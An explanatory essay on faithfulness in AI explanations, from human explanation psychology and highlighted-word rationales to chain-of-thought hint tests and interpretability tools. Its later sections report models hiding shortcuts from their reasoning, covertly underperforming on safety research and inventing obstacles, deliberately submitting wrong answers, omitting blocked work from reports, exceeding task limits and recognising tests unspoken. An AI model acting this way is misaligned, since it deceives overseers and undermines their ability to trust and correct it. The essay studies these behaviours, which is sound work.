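Even when the foil is settled, people mention only a few of the causes. A full account of a forest fire would include lightning, dry leaves, oxygen and much else, but most people would just say "lightning". The psychologist Denis Hilton suggested that speakers leave out conditions they expect the listener to take for granted. Experimenters have also found that when an outcome needed both a normal event and an abnormal one, people prefer to explain it by the abnormal one. Attribution software usually lists the inputs with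 the largest attribution scores instead. A loan officer may take the top input to be what is unusual about the applicant, but the software doesn't select inputs for being unusual.

Miller adds that a statistical generalisation rarely satisfies people unless it comes with a cause. An applicant who hears that people with short job histories default more often will want to know why. If the explanation leaves that out, the reader may fill it in. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a system that flags a patient as being at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The clinician is then tempted to use the low blood pressure to explain what is happening in the patient's body. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of AI support for clinical decisions, also warns against mistaking an explanation of the model's output for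 a medical one.

Human explanations are also social, because people adjust them to what they think the listener already believes. Physicians interviewed by Lamia Alam said they explain diagnoses using logical arguments, test results, images, analogies and emotional appeals. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* reports that their choice depended on the patient and on how far the diagnosis had progressed. A patient given such an explanation can reasonably assume that the physician left out what did not matter. That assumption is unsafe for a list of five words from LIME, which may have only five because somebody set that limit.

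### Overrating one's own understanding

In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood zips, cylinder locks and helicopters on a scale from 1 to 7. People tended to rate themselves towards the top. Their ratings fell after they had to write out, step by step, how each device worked, and fell further after they had to answer a specific question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms, natural processes and political policies in this way, but generally not their knowledge of facts or stories.

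Michael Chromik and colleagues found this illusion of understanding among people using a system that predicts whether borrowers will default. The illusion may also be harder to correct when people are judging their understanding of a machine. Romain Cadario and colleagues asked people to explain how either a doctor or an AI system detects skin cancer. Trying to explain the method helped people realize how little they knew about it, but this worked less well for the AI system than for the doctor.

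This is a problem for anyone who tests explanations by asking users whether they now understand. A better test is to ask users to predict the system's next output, which can also show them what they have missed.

People can also form a causal belief almost instantly from very little evidence. Robert Thorstad and Phillip Wolff had a man stand at the back of a lift and move his hands apart whenever the doors began to close. An accomplice outside pressed the button each time, so the doors opened again. Most passengers later gave explanations in which the man controlled the doors. When asked what they had finally concluded, they were less sure of this than they had been in the moment, but had not dropped the idea altogether.

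A highlighted word next to a prediction invites the same quick inference, even from people trained in statistics. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists visual tools for inspecting a model that predicted people's incomes. The tools seemed to encourage them to judge the model quickly, based on a superficial story rather than critical examination.

The opposite error is to reject a correct explanation. People who know of several possible causes tend to discount some of them. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on, they attribute the wet grass to the sprinkler until they learn that it rained, and then they doubt the sprinkler's role, even though both could have wetted the grass. If software predicts poor grass growth and gives weeds as the reason, a farmer who knows that the soil is bad may dismiss the explanation, even though the model did respond to the weeds. Background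 conditions can have a similar effect. "Six units of alcohol put this driver over the limit" can sound wrong to someone who is thinking about the large meal the driver ate first.

People also like explanations with few causes. Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient with two symptoms, which either one disease or two diseases could explain. They found the single disease more satisfying, and gave it up only after seeing considerable evidence that two were more probable. But when Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked about everyday puzzles, such as why China's population kept rising under the one-child policy, people preferred answers with more causes, and accepted them even when some of the causes were false.

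A counterfactual explanation that names a single change appeals to people's preference for simplicity, but it may lead a loan applicant to believe that no other change would have helped.

### What doctors and patients prefer

Despite these habits, people differ in the explanations they want. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with patient proxies, people who stand in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations.

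The two groups may differ because they compare the outcome with different alternatives. A physician choosing a treatment needs to know what is going on in the body, while a patient may be wondering what would have led to a better result. A counterfactual seems to answer the patient's question. But "With lower blood pressure, the system would have put you at low risk" describes the system, and a patient could easily hear it as a promise about their health.

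People's satisfaction with an explanation is a weak guide to how well it helps them predict a system's outputs. Greta Warren and colleagues had people use a system that predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Some read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Others read causal ones, such as that John was over the limit because he drank a lot. The people who read counterfactuals were more satisfied and reported more trust, but both kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of the system's outputs equally. In a related experiment, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne did find an objective difference. Counterfactuals brought people's own decisions about driving closer to the system's recommendations, which is an improvement only if those recommendations are right.

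### Causes and intentions

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. The viewers described the shapes as if they had emotions and intentions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people do the same with AI models, and that researchers had left this out of their definitions of a good explanation.

Social attribution differs from causal attribution in that it reads beliefs, goals or intentions into the chain of causes, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". If a translation program always gives "doctor" a masculine ending, the causal explanation lies in patterns in its training data. A user may still conclude that the program believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

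Such readings can be reasonable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people can explain the same thing in several ways. They can explain a bird's flight by thrust and lift, by what wings are for, or by what the bird wants. People can often predict behaviour well from wants and beliefs without knowing the mechanism. A customer who thinks of a loan model as a cautious bank employee may guess many of its decisions correctly. But the customer will guess wrong when the model decides differently from such an employee, which is when the customer most needs an explanation.

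Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, build this into their definition of an explanation. On their account, an explanation has two parts. The evidence is information extracted from the model, such as a gradient or a parameter. The interpretation is the meaning that a person gives to it. In symbols,

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

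where e is the evidence, x the input, ŷ the prediction, M the model and g the interpretation. The evidence can be perfectly accurate while g is wrong. Suppose a network tells zebras from salmon, and the evidence is that a certain layer mattered. One person may take the layer to detect stripes and gills, and another may take it to detect savannas and rivers. Rizzo and colleagues therefore treat an interpretation as a hypothesis, which somebody should be able to test. They warn that everyday talk of beliefs and desires produces hypotheses that sound right and may not describe the model.

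### A faithful marking that readers can misread

Jacovi and Goldberg work out the consequences for one popular kind of explanation, in which software marks the words in a text that were important to a decision. Marking words after the fact has the weaknesses of any post-hoc method, so some researchers built the marking into the model. A component called the selector reads the whole text and marks some of the words. Another component, the predictor, receives only the marked words and gives the answer. In symbols,

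m(x) = m_p( m_s(x) ⊙ x )

where x is the text, m_s is the selector, m_p is the predictor, and ⊙ means keeping the marked words and blanking out the rest.

Researchers called these markings faithful because the predictor received only the marked words, so nobody has to estimate which words it used. Jacovi and Goldberg list three possible uses for such a marking. Someone affected by a decision might dispute it by objecting that the model ignored a word or drew the wrong conclusion from the words it kept. A developer might use the marking to find out which of the two components made an error. A user who does not know the right answer might take the marking as advice, and trust the model more or less depending on whether the marked words seem relevant. All three uses can fail even though the marking is faithful.

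### When the pattern carries the answer

The selector and the predictor usually learn together. Training rewards them for correct answers but doesn't require the marked words themselves to carry the information. The selector could work out the answer from the full text, then mark words near the beginning for "positive" and words near the end for "negative". The predictor could then get the answer from the position of the marked words and ignore their meaning. A person would look in the marked words for a reason they don't contain.

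Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation because it carries information in a way the reader does not expect. In other versions they describe, commas could stand for one class and full stops for another, or, with several classes, the selector could remove every sign of all but one, so that the predictor chooses that class by default.

To see whether this could happen, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the pattern of marking, without access to the words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time for a model by Tao Lei and colleagues. For the same model on a task about medical evidence, it was right 33.45% of the time, about the same as the 33.33% expected from guessing. For FRESH, a system that trains the selector and the predictor separately, it was right only 54.23% of the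 time on the film reviews.

They also counted commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features in the marked text, and tried to predict the decisions from those counts. For Lei's model on film reviews, the predictions were right 57.83% of the time, compared with 51.22% using the same counts from the full text, so the selection had made the punctuation more informative.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that the pattern contains information about the decision, but the experiment does not prove that the predictor uses it, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. A pattern can be informative even if the predictor ignores it. If enthusiastic reviewers tend to save their verdict for the last line and unhappy ones open with it, a selector that simply marks the verdict will mark different places, and the predictor may still rely on the words. A more direct test would keep the pattern and replace the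 marked words with neutral ones. If the predictor then gave the same answers as before, the pattern would be the cause.

### When the selector decides first

An explanation can also fail by highlighting words that support the model's answer but did not lead to it. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review that a model wrongly classifies as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the model's training data, "Iran" was more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" was, since many reviewers write that they were "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive.

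The developers have also trained the selector to mark the words people mark when they justify their own judgements. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so when the selector picks "negative" because of "Iran", it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, as are 90% of those containing "Iran". A selector that passes on "disappointed" only when it has also found "Iran" turns a weak signal into a strong one. About 90% of the reviews from which the predictor receives "disappointed" are then negative, so it learns to answer "negative" whenever it receives the word. A person who reads the marking would think the model gave one word too much weight. The model's actual fault is a prejudice about Iran, which studying the marked word would not reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg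 call this a dominant selector.

They write that such a model has an incentive "to lie and pretend" that it made an innocent mistake. This is itself a social attribution, and a stronger one than is needed to explain the example. Training rewarded the selector for correct answers and for markings that look human, and together these rewards are enough to produce the result without any intention to deceive.

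Their other example is a long product review that praises a book holder as sturdy but complains about its price. One imaginary selector marks only the word "nice". Another marks passages from across the review that together represent it fairly. Both models classify the review as positive. A customer who suspects that the sturdiness should not have counted can at least check whether the second selector marked it. The word "nice" gives them nothing to check, because they can't see what led the first selector to pick it.

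On the film reviews, three of these models also made between 13% and 22% more errors than comparable models that read the full text. A person can mark the words behind a judgement without judging any worse, so a reader would not expect the marking to lead to more errors.

### Matching the mechanism to what readers expect

The markings in these examples are faithful by the standard researchers had been using, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the standard is incomplete. They keep the usual meaning of "faithful" and add a condition called alignment, which a faithful explanation meets if the model also behaves as people infer from it. What people infer depends on the task and on what they want to do with the answer, so the same explanation can be aligned for one use and misaligned for another.

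Some neural networks consist of blocks named after the jobs they are meant to do, such as "find" or "count". A diagram showing which blocks ran, and in what order, accurately describes the computation. But if the "count" block does something other than counting, the diagram still misleads anyone who reads the label.

When an explanation marks words in a text, a reader may reasonably take the marked words as a summary made before anyone knew the answer, or as evidence gathered afterwards to support it.

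| What the reader may assume about the marked words | If they are a summary | If they are evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They support the decision | No | Yes |
| The selector picked them after the decision | No | Yes |
| They are enough to reach the decision | Yes | Yes |
| The selector picked them before the decision | Yes | No |
| The selector picked them without regard to the decision | Yes | No |
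| They include everything that informed the decision | Yes | No |

When a model selects text before predicting, a selector that has learned the task can reach a decision before it marks anything. The sequence is then predict, select, predict, although the model looks like a summariser. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such a model guarantees none of the six assumptions. That is slightly too strong for the third, because the predictor did reach its answer using only the marked text. But the reader has no guarantee that the meaning of the words was enough. A selector with no training on the task could produce real summaries, but no model they knew of had one.

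Jacovi and Goldberg reached the two expectations by argument, without asking readers what they took the markings to mean. Under their definition, a developer cannot tell whether an explanation is aligned without finding out what its users infer from it, and that requires experiments.

### Predict, select, verify

Developers control how a model works but not what people read into its explanations, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose first choosing which expectation to meet and then building the model to meet it. They choose the expectation that an explanation gives evidence for the model's decision.

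1. The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector marks some of the words, h.
3. The system runs the predictor again on the marked words alone, and accepts the marking only if the answer is the same, m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

The selector can no longer pass the answer to the predictor, because the predictor produces its answer before the selector runs. Accuracy does not suffer, since the predictor receives the full text. Readers can rightly treat the marked words as supporting evidence, because the third step has checked that they support the answer.

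Passing the check does not show that the marked words are the reason for the answer. In the film review example, the predictor might read the whole review, having learned the same prejudice about Iran, and answer "negative" because of the word "Iran". If the selector marks "disappointed", the predictor may well answer "negative" from that word alone, so the marking passes. The marked word does support the answer, but the reader still cannot see that "Iran" produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the marking need not contain all the evidence, but a reader who sees one marked word next to an answer will probably take it for the reason. The remedy is therefore aligned only for people who know that they are looking at some of the evidence.

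The third step also depends on how the predictor treats fragments of text. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore used BERT, a language model that learned by filling in blanks, and trained it further on texts with words randomly removed. But earlier work by Shi Feng and colleagues found that models often keep their answer when surprisingly few words remain, so a fragment can pass the check even if it means nothing to a person.

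Many different markings will usually pass, so the system needs a way to choose a useful one. Here Jacovi and Goldberg return to the foil. The user looks at the model's answer c and names the answer they expected instead, ĉ. They then mark the words h that they think support ĉ, and the predictor runs on those words. If it does not answer ĉ, the user has learned that the model does not count those words as evidence for it. If it does answer ĉ, a search looks for the fewest extra words that bring the model back to its original answer:

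minimise |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and m_p( (h + h_Δ) ⊙ x ) = c

The extra words, h_Δ, are the explanation. They answer the question "Given what I pointed to, why c rather than ĉ?"

In one example, a model classified a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. A version of the procedure that picks h automatically showed that the model would have classified the story as business without the headline. Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to change the classification. A developer can use this result because it traces the error to specific words in the headline.

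The procedure should also do better on the film review. A user who expected "positive" might mark "interesting", and the model would presumably classify that word alone as positive. Adding "disappointed" may not change the result, since the model classified the review as positive when "Hawaii" replaced "Iran" and "disappointed" was still there. The search would then have to add "Iran", which would reveal the prejudice. This assumes that the model classifies fragments much as it classifies the full review, and it depends on the user marking a helpful word. A user who marked nothing and accepted "disappointed" as the evidence would learn no more than before.

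Jacovi and Goldberg showed that the method runs. They gave a few examples, all of cases where the model was wrong, but did not test whether people who use the method understand the model better.

### Whether an explanation should aim to convince

Jacovi and Goldberg strongly oppose making plausibility a goal for explanations, even though requiring it may seem like a way to prevent Trojan explanations, which tend to look strange. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's markings with the ones people make, or by asking people what they think of the model's markings.

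Their argument starts from why people explain things: to learn, to check what someone else knows, to teach, to assign blame, and to justify themselves or persuade. Persuasion serves the explainer, but the person who receives an AI system's explanation wants to find out how the system reached its decision, not to be talked into accepting it, even if it is right. When the decision is wrong, a system built to be convincing will make the error harder to notice. They therefore regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem as well as a technical one. Their film review supports this argument more than they point out, because the selector hid "Iran" only after its developers had trained it to mark what people would mark.

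There is evidence that fluent explanations can give people an unearned sense of expertise. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The polished explanations had this effect on users, though it weakened sharply with clinical training and did not vanish. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that the lay participants were more inclined to defer to the tool, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

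One argument for plausibility is that the people who use explanations want it. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians said they wanted explanations that fitted how they already thought about a patient. Some also wanted plausible explanations that could challenge their view, and one senior doctor said a plausible explanation would oblige them to "rethink". An explanation that made no sense to this doctor would probably not have that effect, even if the model was right and the doctor was wrong. Rizzo and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that an explanation must be faithful and that plausibility is important but not essential.

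Distinguishing understandable explanations from convincing ones resolves much of the disagreement. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations that people can follow, and their contrastive procedure selects, from the markings that pass the check, one that means something to the user. But they object to rewarding a system for explanations that persuade people. A developer can respect both points by first establishing that a set of explanations is faithful, and only then choosing the clearest.

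Explanations should be made faithful to the model before they are made acceptable to people, especially when the model's real reasons are implausible. LIME found that the atheism classifier based one decision partly on the words "Posting" and "Host", which nobody would accept as reasons for calling a post atheist. A method trained to produce acceptable reasons would have replaced them with words about religion.

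## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences when a user asks why, whereas feature attributions require a separate method and leave the user to work out what the numbers mean. But the model learned to write from human text, including many explanations, so it can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason is faithful to how it produced the answer.

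Suppose the bank gives its loan files to a language model, and the model recommends refusing the applicant from the earlier example. The loan officer could see four kinds of explanation next to that recommendation, and they differ in how they relate to what caused the recommendation.

### Four things a user may see

Many current models write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. If the model writes "debts are more than a third of income" and then recommends a refusal, that sentence was one of the inputs to the recommendation. A researcher can test whether the sentence affected the recommendation by deleting it and letting the model finish again.

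The reasoning may leave out things that affected the decision, though. The model has the whole file as input, and it does a lot of calculation between tokens that doesn't appear in the text. The twelve months in the job could push it towards a refusal without being mentioned. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) also cites experiments in which models reached correct answers after reasoning traces that meant nothing to a reader.

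Most users never see the trace. Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what seems to be a summary. A summary can leave out the one line that would have made the loan officer suspicious, and the officer has no way to notice that it is missing.

A justification written after the answer has a weaker connection to the decision. It cannot have caused the answer, and it is accurate only if the model can report what happened earlier. Sometimes a different model writes the justification. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write justifications for answers that DeepSeek R1 had produced. V3 could argue for those answers but had no information about how R1 had reached them.

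The fourth kind comes from a separate tool that examines the numbers inside the model while it works and translates some of them into words. It does not depend on what the model writes about itself, but it can mistranslate.

| What the officer sees | Could this text have helped cause the answer? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | Yes, because the model uses it as input | Which unwritten influences also counted |
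| A summary of that reasoning | No, if the model writes it only for the user | What the summary left out |
| A justification written afterwards | No | Whether it matches what happened |
| A tool's reading of internal activity | No, though the activity itself could have | Whether the translation is right, and whether that activity mattered |

### The hint test

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version of this test that uses multiple-choice questions.

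1. Ask the model a question x. It writes its reasoning c and gives an answer ŷ.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and call it L_h.
3. Ask the question again with a hint in front, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is L_h." The model writes new reasoning c_h and gives an answer ŷ_h.
4. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, so that ŷ_h = L_h.
5. Check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint.

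The result is a rate:

faithfulness = (switched cases where c_h mentions the hint) / (all switched cases)

If a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions when given a hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 140 of those cases, the rate is 70%. The other 800 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint changed the model's answer.

The test gives good evidence of a cause because the researcher changes the input and sees the answer change. The evidence is imperfect because many models answer with some randomness. Suppose each question has four options and, without any hint, the model would change 6% of its answers on a second attempt, spread evenly over the other three options. Then 20 of the 200 switches happened by chance, and the model was right not to mention a hint in those cases. The true rate would be 140 out of 180, or 78%. A tester can estimate this correction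 by asking each question twice without a hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote explanations in its favour that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Those models had not had the later training that rewards long reasoning before an answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to test two models that had this training, and found that the problem remained. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

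Newer results show higher rates of acknowledgment, but they vary a lot between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and they also differed between models from the same developer, such as Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) and QwQ-32B (56.3%).

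The two tests differed too much for the rise from 25% to 70% to be read as a year's progress. DeepSeek R1 took part in both, possibly in different versions, and scored 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*. The hints, the questions and the way of judging a mention all affect the figure. *Lie to Me* used a Claude Sonnet model as its main judge and a two-stage procedure as a second one. The second judge gave an average of 82.6%, higher rates for all but two of the models, and a different ranking. The main judge rated OLMo-3.1-32B-Think well above the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think, by 81.0% to 56.9%, while the second rated the smaller model higher, by 80.2% to 71.9%. Because the judges disagree about which of these two models is more faithful, the rates are not a sound basis for a buyer to choose between them.

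Part of the difficulty is that a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. For example, it might write that a professor favours option C, dismiss the professor's view and then choose C for other stated reasons. Judges would disagree about whether that counts as an admission. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns that checks for particular words can mislead, since a model may also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

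### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint test shows that an explanation leaves something out, but it does not show what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps.

The researchers first built a more readable imitation of the model. Its 30 million units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced how the features influenced one another and found two parallel routes to the model's answer.

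The first route approximates the sum of 36 and 59. Features for adding "something near 57" lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The second route computes only the last digit. One feature detects that a number ends in 9, another combines an ending of 6 with an ending of 9, and a third indicates that the sum ends in 5. Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, even though the approximate route is off by 3.

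The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is how schools teach addition, and the arithmetic is correct, but it does not describe the two routes. The researchers found those routes again when they traced the answer in this longer conversation.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to do addition through training that rewarded correct predictions, whatever method it used. Neither process forces the model's explanation to match its actual method.

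The imitation, like any simplified copy, could have been misleading, so the researchers also intervened inside the original model, as described earlier for the two-unit loan network. They found that the feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the feature does supply the last digit.

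This is strong evidence for one part of the mechanism, but it does not rule out a third route that the tool did not detect. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also say that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, adds that a person needs several hours to understand how the model processes a prompt of a few dozen words.

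### Justifications that turn out to be right

A model's account of itself is not always made up, though the addition example, often the only one people remember, suggests that it is. In a counterexample from the same paper, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and a mild headache, and asked the model which further symptom to check. It chose visual disturbances and then explained that her symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

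The question did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for the condition were active before the model answered, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, which would be a sign of a gallbladder problem. The justification the model wrote after its answer therefore named a real cause of that answer.

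In another case, a man had grown tired and short of breath over a month, his ankles were swollen, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its long explanation cited the danger of a heart attack and related conditions. Features for those conditions were active, but the trace showed only weak links from the man's symptoms to these features, and the researchers were unsure whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses at all.

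A doctor would see no difference in quality between the two medical justifications. The addition steps look just as sound, but they misdescribed how the model did the addition.

Reasoning written before the answer varies in the same way. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active as it wrote. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer, though its written working looked like a derivation. Here the model acts as Jacovi and Goldberg's dominant selector, except that it also writes the evidence it selects.

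### Training that teaches a model to leave things out

Developers who dislike a model's written reasoning may be tempted to train the model to write something else. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

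Anyone who judged that run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The penalty applied to the text, so changing the text was one way to avoid it. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This was one training run at one company, but any developer who penalises a model's reasoning text risks the same result.

Models are also getting better at changing their reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports on tests in which OpenAI instructed its models to alter their written reasoning. For reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI considers a high rate undesirable because a model that can control its reasoning could tailor it to whoever is reading. In some successful simulated attacks,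 GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning and only issued commands. A model that can hide something does not necessarily do so often, and OpenAI says that Astra does not routinely deceive users.

A more worrying result is that a model performed worse on safety research without being asked to. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI report on matched pairs of coding tasks, one presented as research on AI safety and the other as research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the other. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in ordinary work, where the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of those sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

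The paired tasks work like a hint test, with the description of the work as the hint. They show that the description affects the result and that the model mostly does not mention this in its reasoning, but they do not establish a motive. One OpenAI researcher thinks the model may treat such tasks as questionable but be unwilling to refuse them openly, and says there is no evidence of a strategy.

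Models' reports on their finished work have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

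That last detail is encouraging because it suggests that a model can often report the obstacle when asked. It also means that a user who has not asked should not take the model's silence as a sign that all went well. Suppose the bank's model cannot open an applicant's payslips, so it estimates the income from the job title and writes a clear recommendation that doesn't mention the problem. The recommendation may accurately reflect the figures the model used, but the loan officer would still want to know about the payslips before anything else.

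### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning can leave out what matters. An alternative is to read the model's internal activity directly, but this activity consists of long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to translate these numbers.

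The first copy, V, receives a list of numbers h from inside the original model and writes a description in English. The second copy, R, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make

R( V(h) ) ≈ h

as close as possible. A description that left out most of the information would make the reconstruction poor, so V has a reason to include it.

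Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one scripted scenario, described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's descriptions did, including one that read "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognized it was being tested. In most of the 16, the model almost never wrote that it was being tested.

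If the tool is right, the model's ethical reasons may be sincere, in whatever sense that applies to a model, and still not fully explain why it behaved well. Someone deciding whether to trust the model outside a test would want to know that.

The tool's descriptions are explanations too, and they raise the same questions as other explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. Two copies that learn together could come to use a word in a way that no human reader would guess, much as Jacovi and Goldberg's selector could pass an answer to its predictor through the position of the marked words. The descriptions could also include plausible details that make no difference to the reconstruction, and nothing in the training would remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found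 that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tried, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

Even a perfect translation would show only that certain information was present in the model, not that it affected the answer. In the pre-eclampsia case, the researchers showed the effect by suppressing the features and observing that the answer changed. If a translation describes the model as suspecting that it is being tested, the same kind of experiment is needed before anyone can call that suspicion a cause of the answer.

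Other tools may help because they fail in different ways from a model's explanations of itself. One is the Jacobian lens, which estimates what concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, mostly by discarding groups of data that gave poor readings. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

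Anthropic now relies on such translations to some extent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, but the team has had more success turning internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on this work on its deployed models. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

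### What written reasoning is still good for

Written reasoning still has some value. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the loan file contains a note saying that a senior colleague favours refusal. The note might lead the model to examine the debts more closely, write three sentences about them and recommend refusal on that basis. Those sentences led to the recommendation, but they don't mention the note that prompted them. The hint test would count this as a failure, although the reasoning is incomplete rather than false.

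Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A loan officer reviewing the grounds for a refusal can check what the model wrote about the debts, but an auditor can't use the explanation to find out whether colleagues' opinions are influencing decisions.

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, also provides direct evidence that written reasoning affects what models do. The Decoder reports that the researchers edited models' reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed statements that the situation might be a test, and fewer when they added such statements. The text therefore influenced the models' actions, which a justification written afterwards could not do.

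Reasoning can be especially informative when it counts against the model. In one case from that study, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones. A reader who saw only the submission would have assumed that the model did not know the material. Financial Express reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks. The model often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them, so at least in those runs it had not misread its instructions.

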